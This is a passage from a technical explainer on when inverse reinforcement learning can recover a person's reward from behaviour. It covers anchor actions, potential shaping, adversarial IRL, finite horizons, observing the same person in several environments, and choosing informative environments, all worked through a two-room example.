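|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.47 |
| Leave A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1.53 |
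| Leave B | −1 | 0 |

The observer was wrong only about leaving B, yet the rewards for staying are wrong in both rooms. The equation for $v$ adds up errors along a path of anchor actions, which here alternates between the rooms. Starting from B, the error of 1 recurs every second step and adds up to $1/(1-0.81)\approx5.26$. Starting from A, it first occurs one step later and adds up to 4.74. The error in each room's reward for staying is a tenth of that room's total.

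An error that is the same in every state matters much less, because it shifts all the recovered rewards by that amount. To recover the reward up to a constant, the observer only needs an action with the same immediate reward in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that it may be reasonable to give an outside option, such as buying nothing, an immediate reward of zero. But for someone who wants bread, buying nothing is probably worse when the cupboard is empty.

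Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is right about behaviour, because for any policy that gives every action some probability, exactly one reward function fits the policy and gives the anchor its assumed value. For the same reason, nobody can detect a wrong anchor value from the person's choices. But the assumption does restrict what a person can enjoy, since it excludes everyone who minds leaving B.

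### Fixing an average instead

Some problems have no natural anchor, or the person hardly ever chooses it, so its probability is hard to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the anchor with a weighted average. The observer chooses weights $\mu(a|s)$ that add up to 1 in each state and assumes that

$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

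Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor assumption again. Equal weights with $g=0$ make the rewards in each state add up to zero. At temperature 1, the observer finds the reward by solving

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\sum_b\mu(b|s')\,Q(s',b)$$

and then setting $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b|s)Q(s,b)+g(s)$. The title refers to these two stages: a classifier learns to predict the action from the state, and regressions then estimate $Q$.

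Different assumptions of this kind give very different accounts of the original person's behaviour:

| Assumption | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Rewards in each room average 0 | −0.225 | 0.225 | 0.725 | −0.725 |

Once observers have one of these rewards, they can calculate the others without fitting the data again. They can also calculate a reward for a person whose choices don't follow the maximum-entropy model, but the single answer they get might not be the person's actual reward.

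The average can also come from measurements. In medicine, for example, a researcher may have separate records of how patients in each condition fared under standard care. Suppose the observer learns from a second source that the person in the two rooms earns an average of 0 per step in A and 0.84 per step in B. The observer can then recover the original rewards by using the person's choice probabilities as the weights. This result depends on added data about rewards instead of a convention.

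The paper tested its method, GenPQR, against DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and co-authors that needs a fixed anchor action. GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew, while DeepPQR did worse when anchor actions were rare. In a test with 20 actions, adding a separate sample of outcomes improved the result further.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

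An observer may instead assume that the person cares where they are but not what they do there. The formula for the reward must then give the same number for every action in a state. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, this requires

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[P_a(s,s')-P_b(s,s')\bigr]v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that a reward on states alone can explain a policy if and only if some value function satisfies all these equations. The data can therefore rule out this assumption, though they cannot rule out an anchor. In the two rooms, if the reward depends only on the room, the log-odds of choosing B over A equal $0.9\,(v(B)-v(A))$ in either room, so the person must choose B equally often from both. The original person chooses B 67 per cent of the time from A and 84 per cent of the time from B, so no reward on rooms alone can explain these choices.

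For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest finding the value function that comes closest to satisfying the equations in the least-squares sense. For the original person, this gives rewards that are 0.5 higher for staying than for moving in each room, but the true difference is 0 in A and 1 in B.

When the assumption is true, an observer can learn a lot about the reward. Someone with a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B chooses B 71 per cent of the time from either room. The log-odds are 0.9, and dividing them by the discount factor, also 0.9, gives the gap of 1 between the rooms' rewards. A perfect agent's choices showed only that B is at least as good as A. But passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because shaped rewards that depend on actions fit the same choices.

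In larger environments, more than a constant may remain unknown. Any remaining potential must have the same expected value after every action, because otherwise the reward would depend on the action. If each action has only one possible outcome, the potential must be equal at any two states that the person can reach in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that only a constant remains unknown if and only if chains of such pairs connect all the states.

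A commuter's day can fail this test. The commuter takes the bus or the train from home to the office, then goes directly home. The bus and the train are linked because the commuter chooses between them, but home and the office have no links. Adding 1 to the reward at home and subtracting $1/0.9\approx1.11$ from the rewards on the bus and the train doesn't change the commuter's choices, because a journey follows every stay at home. The observer can measure how much the commuter prefers the train to the bus but can't tell whether they enjoy travelling. If the commuter could also stay longer at home and at the office, all four states would be linked.

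When actions have random outcomes, the result also requires that the person have, in each state, at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. For example, if two actions each lead to one of three rooms at random, the choice between them gives only one equation for the two differences in value among the rooms.

### An adversarial method that relies on it

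Fu, Luo and Levine's *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tries to separate the reward from the shaping during training. The method trains an imitator and a classifier against each other. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the imitator:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

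Here $\pi$ is the imitator's policy, $g$ is meant to be the reward on states, and $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping. The imitator learns to take steps that the classifier labels as the expert's. If the imitator matches the expert exactly, the best classifier assigns each step a probability of one half, so $f(s,a,s')=\log\pi(a|s)$.

Kang points out that the score $f$ then contains only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which an observer could also estimate by counting. The form imposed on $f$ is what singles out a reward. Kang proves that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, chains of links connect all the states, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. If $g$ may also depend on the action, it can again differ from the true reward by any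 potential shaping term.

Random outcomes matter, as when the door out of A sometimes jams. The probability that the person tries to leave A doesn't depend on whether the door then opens, so $f$ must be the same in both cases, which forces $h(A)=h(B)$. Then $f$ is the same for every action in a room, so it fits only a person who is equally likely to choose each action. A 2024 variant by Zhan and co-authors removes this obstacle by replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value, but it still needs transition probabilities varied enough to rule out every non-constant potential.

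Cao and colleagues also criticise the original paper for not stating precisely what its condition requires of the actions. On some readings, an environment with only one action would satisfy the condition, although an observer learns nothing about the reward from an agent that has no choice.

### Tasks with a known end

If a task has a known last step and the reward stays the same throughout, a person's behaviour changes as the end approaches. These changes can separate immediate rewards from future ones, even when rewards depend on actions.

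Suppose the original person has two steps left in the two rooms, and nothing after that matters to them. At the last step, only the immediate reward counts, so they leave A half the time and stay in B 73 per cent of the time. The observer infers that the two actions in A are equally good and that staying in B is better than leaving it by 1. The observer still does not know how high the rewards in A are compared with those in B.

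One step earlier, the person leaves A 64 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of leaving are 0.56. Since the immediate rewards in A are equal, this preference must come from future rewards. Dividing by the discount factor, 0.9, gives a gap of 0.62 between the last-step values of the rooms. If leaving earns the same in both rooms, these values are $\log(e+1)\approx1.31$ for B and $\log 2\approx0.69$ for A, which gives the same gap. Leaving therefore does earn the same in both, and the observer knows all four rewards up to one constant.

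Kim and colleagues proved a general result on when behaviour determines the reward, for maximum-entropy agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes. Such an agent's behaviour reveals the total reward of each path. Each total is a sum of rewards for individual state-action pairs, so the totals give a system of linear equations. The system has one solution, up to a constant, if the paths visit the state-action pairs in sufficiently different proportions. If the agent can reach every state-action pair in exactly $T_0$ steps from a starting pair, a horizon of $2T_0$ is long enough to determine the reward up to that constant.

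Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes, with two conditions. First, the person must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. Second, different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different expected numbers of visits to the states. Each sequence gives one linear equation for the unknown last-step values, and the observer needs as many independent equations as there are states. In Kim and colleagues' example, every action leads to a completely random next state. This meets the first condition but fails the second, because the person's actions never affect where they go.

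The first condition fails in an environment that cycles. Suppose nobody can stay in either room, and a red door and a blue door both lead from each room to the other. The observer can find out which door the person prefers in each room. But a person who starts in A is in A at every second step whichever doors they choose, so adding 100 to both rewards in A doesn't change their choices at any horizon.

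This problem does not arise if every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other and the lengths of the environment's loops have no common factor greater than 1. Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that checks this in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet the condition on loops, since it creates a loop of length 1. They therefore recommend that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze let the mouse stay in place.

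Cao and colleagues show that if outcomes are certain, the starting state allows staying, and every other state is at most $d$ steps away, then $d+1$ steps are enough, which means two steps in the two rooms. They also consider three states in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and seven steps are enough. The numbers of visits to A, B and C are (4, 3, 0) for the path ABABABA, (3, 3, 1) for ABACBAB, and (3, 2, 2) for ACBACBA, and these three vectors are linearly independent.

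These results depend on knowing the person's reward for each final state. Kim and colleagues set it to zero, while Cao and colleagues allow any known value. If the final reward is unknown, potential shaping again makes different rewards indistinguishable. However many steps the task has, someone who gets an extra 1 for finishing in B behaves at every step like someone with no final reward who earns 0 for staying in A, 0.9 for leaving A, −0.1 for staying in B and −1 for leaving B. The observer also needs many repetitions of the task to estimate the choice probabilities separately for each step.

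### Rewards that rarely change or share a few features

Preferences may also change during a task. For example, an animal may explore, become thirsty and later head home. If the reward can differ at every step, the observer can assign each state a separate reward at each step. Shehab and colleagues limit this freedom with two alternative assumptions.

One assumption is that the reward changes as few times as possible. An algorithm based on this assumption starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. It then repeats the search on the steps before that stretch until it reaches the beginning. This procedure provably gives the smallest possible number of changes.

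The test used a grid of 25 cells with five actions, random wind and a horizon of 50 steps. Each of ten random reward functions changed five times. The score in the table measures how closely the estimated timing of the changes matches the true timing. It is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random guesses.

| Observed trajectories | Agreement | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
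| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With less data, the estimated probabilities are less certain, so a reward with too few changes can still fit. Even on this small grid, the algorithm needed millions of trajectories to find all five changes. The scores measure only how well it identified when the reward changed, not whether the recovered rewards were correct.

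The other assumption is that the reward at every step combines the same few features in different proportions. If each column of a table lists the rewards for one step, this means the table has low rank, or few linearly independent columns. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute that is easier to compute.

In their test, the true reward had two features, being at home and being at a water source, whose weights drifted at random. The researchers inferred rewards from the exact policy on the open grid. They then calculated the best policy for each inferred reward on two altered grids, one with blocked passages and one with cells where every action fails 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how well each policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The scores are log-likelihoods, so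 values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Blocked passages | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Best for the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Best for the reward from a 2022 method for drifting weights | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Best for a reward that never changes | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

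The low-rank reward came close to the true one on both grids. On the grid with blocked passages, the other two inferred rewards predicted behaviour worse than the old policy did. However, the comparison favours the low-rank assumption because the researchers built the true reward from two features. They did not test cases where a person's preferences lack this structure.

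## Observing the same person in several environments

The assumptions in the last section replace evidence that one environment cannot supply. An observer can gather some of that evidence by changing the environment and watching the same person again. For a maximum-entropy agent, two environments are often enough to find the reward up to a constant. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less in each environment, so the observer needs more environments and has to choose them carefully.

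### A jammed door

The shaped version of the person in the two rooms has a potential of 5 in A and earns 4.5 for leaving B. When the doors work, both the original person and the shaped version go to B and stay there.

Suppose the door out of B jams, so that "move" in B leads back to B. The original person still stays, because trying the door earns nothing. The second person earns 4.5 for every attempt and never reaches A, where later penalties used to cancel that reward. Trying the door forever is worth 45 and staying is worth 10, so this person keeps trying the door, and the observer can now tell the two apart.

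This works because the person earns the 4.5 for trying to leave, whether or not they succeed. Suppose a third person earns it only for moving from B to A. The shaping term for a step from B back to B is $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so a failed attempt earns this person nothing and they stay in B, like the original person. No other change to the doors would tell the two apart either, so the observer has to change the discount factor instead.

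Even when the jammed door lets us tell people apart, a perfect agent's choice gives only an inequality. If someone stays in B, staying earns them at least as much as trying the door. That rules out the person in the first two-room table who earned 1.5 for leaving B, but it doesn't show how much more, if any, staying earns.

### Changing the discount factor

Call the new discount factor $\tilde\gamma$. We can split a shaping term made for 0.9 into two parts:

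$$0.9\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\bigl[\tilde\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr]+(0.9-\tilde\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is potential shaping for the new discount factor, so it does not affect behaviour. The rest acts as a real reward for arriving in $s'$. With a potential of 5 in A and a new factor of 0.5, it adds 2 to the reward for every step that ends in A. This is why, in the earlier example, the person with the shaped reward chose A at 0.5 while the person with the original reward still chose B.

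An observer can't easily change how patient a person is, but can get a similar effect by ending the task at random. If the task ends after each step with probability 4/9, a discount factor of 0.9 acts like one of 0.5. This works only if nothing after the end matters to the person, and if someone who has just earned 4.5 for leaving B keeps it when the task ends before the later penalties arrive.

### Two environments and a maximum-entropy agent

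A maximum-entropy agent's choice frequencies show how much the values of its actions differ, so a second environment adds much more information. At temperature 1, the original person stays in B 84 per cent of the time when the doors work and 73 per cent of the time when the door out of B is jammed. When the door is jammed, both actions lead back to B, so future rewards cancel out. The log-odds of staying are 1, which equals the difference between the immediate rewards for staying and trying to leave.

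With working doors, the log-odds were 1.69. The extra 0.69 must come from the future, and dividing it by the discount factor shows that being in B is worth 0.76 more than being in A. The working doors alone had left two unknown numbers, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$. Replacing $v(B)$ with $v(A)+0.76$ in the earlier formulas gives

$$r(A,\text{stay})=r(A,\text{leave})=r(B,\text{leave})=-1.09+0.1\,v(A),\qquad r(B,\text{stay})=-0.09+0.1\,v(A).$$

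Staying in B earns 1 more than each of the other three actions, and those three earn the same. Only a constant remains unknown.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this to work. Take two environments with the same states and actions, one with discount factor $\gamma$ and transition probabilities $P$, the other with $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde P$. Look for two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ on the states that satisfy

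$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P_a(s,s')\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action. Some constant functions always do. The pair of environments is value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant function in it. In that case, if any reward fits a maximum-entropy agent's policies in both environments, it is unique up to a constant.

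The proof is short, given what we know about one environment. Suppose two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ both fit both policies. Since they fit the policy in the first environment, they differ there by potential shaping:

$$r_2(s,a)-r_1(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The two rewards also fit the policy in the second environment, so their difference also equals a shaping term with some other potential $\tilde\Phi$, computed with $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde P$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the equation in the condition, with $\Phi$ as $w$ and $\tilde\Phi$ as $\tilde w$. One of the potentials must then be constant, and shaping with a constant potential only adds the same constant to every reward.

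The converse also holds. If the equation has a solution in which neither function is constant, we can add the corresponding shaping term to the true reward. The new reward fits both policies, and it differs from the true one by more than a constant.

For the two rooms with and without the jam, the condition consists of four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stay in A:}&\quad 0.1\,w(A)=0.1\,\tilde w(A)\\
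\text{leave A:}&\quad w(A)-0.9\,w(B)=\tilde w(A)-0.9\,\tilde w(B)\\
\text{stay in B:}&\quad 0.1\,w(B)=0.1\,\tilde w(B)\\
\text{try to leave B:}&\quad w(B)-0.9\,w(A)=0.1\,\tilde w(B)
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third equations make the two functions equal. The fourth then gives $w(B)=w(A)$, so both functions are constant and the pair is value-distinguishing. The two-room example with working doors and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 is also value-distinguishing. The equations for staying give $\tilde w=0.2\,w$, and the equation for leaving A becomes $0.8\,w(A)=0.8\,w(B)$, so both functions are again constant.

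Cao and colleagues tested the idea on their problem with 10 states and 5 actions, where one exact policy had not been enough to recover the reward. They added a second policy, produced by the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. From all six random starting points, the fitting procedure then recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

### The reward has to stay the same

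The theorem assumes that both policies come from the same reward, which the observer can partly check. In the two rooms, there are four equations for three unknown differences in value, so the spare equation constrains the frequencies of staying in A, leaving A and staying in B. If the person feels trapped by the jammed door and so enjoys room B less, these frequencies will generally not satisfy that constraint.

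The check does not cover the action that the jam affects. Suppose the original person finds a stuck door annoying, so that each failed attempt costs them 1. They now stay in B 88 per cent of the time with the jam, and the observer, who assumes that trying the door always earns the same, infers the following:

| Action | True reward with working doors | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
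| Leave A | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.89 |
| Leave B | 0 | −1.11 |

The inferred reward fits the behaviour in both environments perfectly. It is a shaped version of the original, with a potential of 1.11 in B, so it rewards entering B and penalises leaving. Using a second environment replaces the assumption that an anchor action has a known reward with the assumption that each action has the same reward in both environments. The new assumption is often easier to believe, but like the old one, it can be false without the behaviour showing it.

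### Counting independent equations

Checking every possible pair of functions would be impractical in a large environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a count. With $n$ states and actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$, they stack the equations into one matrix and require

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

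The rank is the number of independent equations. There are $2n$ unknown state values, $n$ for each environment, but a constant added to every reward cannot be determined from behaviour, so the required rank is $2n-1$. In the two rooms, the four equations have rank 3, as required. With three environments, a larger matrix must have rank $3n-1$.

The condition usually holds when the environments differ in many ways. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where a move went to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other.

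When the environments differ only in their discount factor, the requirement is the same as for recovering a reward on states from a single environment. The commuter from the last section does not meet this requirement, because they stop at home once a day whatever else they choose, so adding 100 to the rewards at home changes none of their choices at any discount factor.

Some parts of a reward function can't be recovered however many environments the observer uses. Suppose it is sunny or rainy in the two rooms, and the person can't affect the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days then changes none of the person's choices, so the observer can't learn whether the person enjoys the sun. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any exogenous variable, meaning a part of the state that depends only on its own past. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control demand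 or the stock market.

In one test, Rolland and colleagues used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so the rank had to be 799, but it was only 552. They then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its investment. This left only three unknown weights, and two environments determined the reward exactly. They also determined the constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every state.

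### Nearly the same environment twice

The rank condition treats a tiny difference between environments like a large one, but an observer with limited data can't. Suppose the door out of B jams in a fraction $q$ of attempts in the second environment. The fourth equation for the two rooms then reduces to

$$0.9\,q\,\bigl(w(B)-w(A)\bigr)=0,$$

so any $q$ above zero satisfies the condition. But to infer the reward, the observer has to divide by $q$. If the measured log-odds of staying in B with the faulty door are off by some amount, the inferred difference between the rewards for staying and leaving is off by that amount divided by $q$.

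After about 3,000 visits to B, the typical error in these log-odds is 0.05. If the door always jams, the error in the reward difference is also 0.05. If it jams once in a hundred attempts, the error is 5, which is five times the true difference of 1. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, the observer would need about 10,000 times as many visits to bring the error back down to 0.05.

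Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the recovered reward depends mainly on this kind of near-dependence between equations. Errors in the transition probabilities matter too. A small error can turn dependent equations into independent ones, so a rank calculated from estimates may be misleading. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second smallest singular value $\sigma$ of the estimated matrix, which is close to zero when the equations are nearly dependent. With $k$ actions, the true environments satisfy the condition if

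$$\sigma>\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any transition matrix, measured in the spectral norm. For the fully jammed door, $\sigma$ is about 0.14, and the guarantee tolerates an error of about 5 percentage points in the jamming probability. For a door that jams 1 per cent of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.0045 and the tolerance is about 0.2 percentage points.

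### Searching with gambles

With a perfect agent, the observer must infer the reward from many yes-or-no answers. Amin and Singh show how to do this efficiently when rewards depend on states and the observer can set any transition probabilities. Their search has two stages and never needs more than two actions.

The first stage finds the best and worst states with two knockout tournaments. The observer puts the states in pairs and builds an environment where, from each state, the agent can only stay or move to the other state in its pair. If the agent stays in one state and leaves the other, it prefers the one where it stays. All the pairs fit in a single environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The second tournament finds the worst state by advancing the less preferred state of each pair.

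With 100 states, the number of candidates falls from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes seven environments. The two tournaments can share the same seven environments because, after the first round, the 50 winners compete for best and the 50 losers compete for worst, so no state is needed in both.

The second stage measures every other state against these two. The observer makes the best and worst states permanent and offers a gamble between them in each remaining state, as in the earlier example with room C. A sequence of gambles closes in on that room's reward of 0.4:

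| Chance that the door leads to B | Choice in C | Remaining range for C's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes the door | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Stays | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | Takes the door | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | Takes the door | 0.375 to 0.40625 |
| 0.390625 | Stays | 0.390625 to 0.40625 |

Each gamble uses the midpoint of the remaining range, so each choice halves that range. After six choices, the midpoint is about 0.398, with an error of at most 0.008. The observer can run the searches for the other 98 states at the same time, with a separate gamble in each state.

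Measuring 100 states to within 0.01 therefore takes $7+6=13$ environments. In general, the number of environments grows in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Adding three environments would make the result about ten times as accurate, and adding three or four would be enough to measure 1,000 states instead of 100.

This search would be hard to carry out in practice. The person must understand 98 gambles, choose perfectly in all of them, and do it again in five more environments. Amin and Singh themselves say it is unrealistic to suppose an observer could influence an agent's environment so freely.

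### The most informative environment

The midpoint gambles are an example of a more general rule for choosing environments. Before the person acts, an observer with a probability for each possible reward can calculate how much the next choice will reduce their uncertainty on average. This expected information is

$$\text{expected information}=H(\text{choice})-\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\text{choice}\mid\text{reward})\bigr].$$

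The first term is the entropy of the observer's prediction of the choice, and the second is the average entropy that would remain if the observer knew the reward. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

A perfect agent without ties always makes the same choice for a given reward, so the second term is zero and the expected information is the entropy of the predicted choice. The observer therefore learns most from the environment where they are least sure what the agent will do. We can call this a maximum-entropy environment, but the entropy here is the observer's uncertainty, whereas in a maximum-entropy model of an agent, the agent's behaviour itself is random.

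Suppose the observer thinks C's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of B yields 0.47 bits, since the person will probably take it. A gamble at 50 per cent yields 1 bit, and so does each later gamble set at the midpoint of the remaining range. If the observer's beliefs about the states are independent, an environment with 98 midpoint gambles yields 98 bits. If the observer expects two rooms to be about equally pleasant, the choice in one helps predict the choice in the other, so the two choices together yield less than 2 bits.

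If an agent chooses partly at random, the observer has to subtract the uncertainty due to that randomness when calculating how much a choice reveals about the reward. Suppose C's reward is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the gamble has a 50 per cent chance of B. A perfect agent's choice shows which reward C has, so it yields 1 bit. If the agent picks the better option only 80 per cent of the time, the observer still predicts an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. But 0.72 bits of that would remain even if the observer knew the reward, so the choice yields only 0.28 bits.

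An observer who considers only the first term could choose a useless environment. If two actions in a room have the same reward and the same consequences, a maximum-entropy agent chooses each half the time, regardless of its rewards elsewhere. The observer is as uncertain as possible about the choice but learns nothing from seeing it.

Offering a perfect agent the same gamble twice adds no information, but with a noisy agent each repetition makes the estimated choice frequencies more accurate. Whatever the environments, a perfect agent's choices can determine its reward function only up to a positive affine transformation.

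### When the observer can only move walls

Most observers can't build arbitrary gambles. Someone who studies a mouse can rearrange the walls of its maze, but can't make a step in one corner move the mouse to another corner. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who has a fixed collection of possible environments and can try only a few of them.

The volume of the feasible set, or more generally the prior probability of the rewards in it, measures how much is still unknown. For each candidate environment, the greedy algorithm finds the response that would shrink the feasible set least. It then picks the environment where that response would shrink the set most, observes the agent, updates the set and repeats. Choosing environments by expected information would instead average over the possible responses.

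Amin and Singh show that the greedy algorithm isn't far from the best possible strategy, even though it picks one environment at a time and could miss combinations that work well together. Their proof relies on observations having diminishing returns. If a new observation would rule a reward out of a small set, it would also have ruled that reward out of any larger set that contains the small one. If some strategy is sure to eliminate a certain share of the rewards with $n$ environments, the greedy algorithm eliminates at least that share minus $\varepsilon$ with $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ environments. For example, it needs at most about 23 environments to come within 1 percentage point of what the best strategy achieves with 5.

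The experiments tested the algorithm in simulated mazes on a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The agent discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step and always acted optimally, and the observer saw its full policy in each maze. After each round, the observer used a version of Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule to pick one reward function from the feasible set. The error is the largest difference between the chosen and true rewards on any single square, averaged over 20 simulations.

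| Way of choosing mazes | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Greedy algorithm | 16 | 0.97 |
| Best rule that ignores earlier results | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy algorithm | 25 | 0.27 |

Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with ten penalty weights each and reported the best combination as the single-maze result, which favored the single-maze approach in the comparison. Its error was still more than half the value of the main prize.

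The difference between errors of 0.97 and 0.27 matters because the small prizes are worth 1, so an observer with an error of 0.97 might miss one almost entirely. The error under the random rules also seemed to stop falling, perhaps because the mazes they usually produced gave the observer no new information. The greedy algorithm could not search all possible mazes, but choosing each one from only ten random candidates was enough to keep its error falling.

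The observer can measure these errors in units of reward because Amin and Singh's method assumes that no reward exceeds 10, and the main prize is worth exactly 10.

### Adding known rewards

In the repeated problem that Amin and colleagues study, the observer can add known rewards to the person's private ones and so doesn't need gambles. The observer picks one state as the zero point and makes it impossible to leave. From every other state, the person can either stay or go to the zero state. In each task, the observer adds a different known reward to each state and sees whether the person stays.

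If a person leaves a state when it has no added reward but stays when 0.5 is added, the person's private reward for that state is between −0.5 and 0. Each task can halve the range for every state at once, so the observer needs only seven tasks to measure rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, whether there are 100 states or a million. No tournament is necessary, because the zero state fixes the zero point and the added rewards fix the unit.

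Amin and colleagues consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. It receives them in an arbitrary order and proposes a policy for each one. The person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of their best policy by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) in the space of rewards that contains the true reward, and it bases its proposals on the reward at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid. The learner then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and uses the new centre for its next proposal.

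The new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller than the old one when there are many states, so the guarantee is weak. With $d$ unknown rewards, the learner makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. For 100 states and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, this is about 164,000. The true number may be far lower, but Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the worst case.

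A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still not know the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about what the person wants.

### Choosing environments by what a mistake would cost

Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects anything. Suppose the observer knows that room C is worth either 0.2 or 0.8, and that room D is worth either 0.500 or 0.501. A well-placed gamble in either room reveals that room's value and yields 1 bit. But a wrong decision about C would reduce total reward by 2.7, while one about D would reduce it by less than 0.005.

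Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by this cost. For a given environment, they take the observer's current probabilities for the possible rewards and ask how much a policy would lose on average, compared with the best policy for each reward. This average loss is the policy's Bayesian regret. They find the policy with the lowest regret in each environment, then show the expert the environment where even that policy has the highest regret:

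$$\max_{\text{environments}}\;\min_{\text{policies}}\;\text{Bayesian regret}.$$

For the gamble in C at 50 per cent, the lowest possible regret is 1.35, because either choice loses 2.7 half the time. For the gamble in D, it is about 0.002. The rule therefore selects C first and may never select D. It also avoids mazes that nobody can solve, because all policies do equally badly there and the regret is zero.

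In one example, an expert walks through a maze with three goal squares and several lava squares. The expert always heads for the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze would never show the other two. The algorithm changed the maze after each demonstration and had located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast this with earlier active methods, in which the learner asks the expert for more demonstrations in particular states of a single environment. Those demonstrations show more of the expert's policy in that environment, but the learner can't use them to distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy.

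The search can stop when the highest regret reaches zero. The observer may still be unsure about many rewards, including those of squares that no sensible route reaches. But the average of the remaining candidate reward functions gives an optimal policy in every environment the observer could have chosen, though perhaps not in others.

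## Using a recovered reward in new circumstances

An observer who has narrowed the possible rewards usually has several left and must pick one. A wrong pick may do no harm, depending on how the observer uses it.

### Copying behaviour and reading preferences

The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to copy the person in the same environment, as apprenticeship learning showed. Skalse and Abate point out that, for a maximum-entropy agent, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the true reward. If the agent is instead perfect and takes each optimal action some of the time, the rewards that fit agree on which policies are best but can disagree about the rest.

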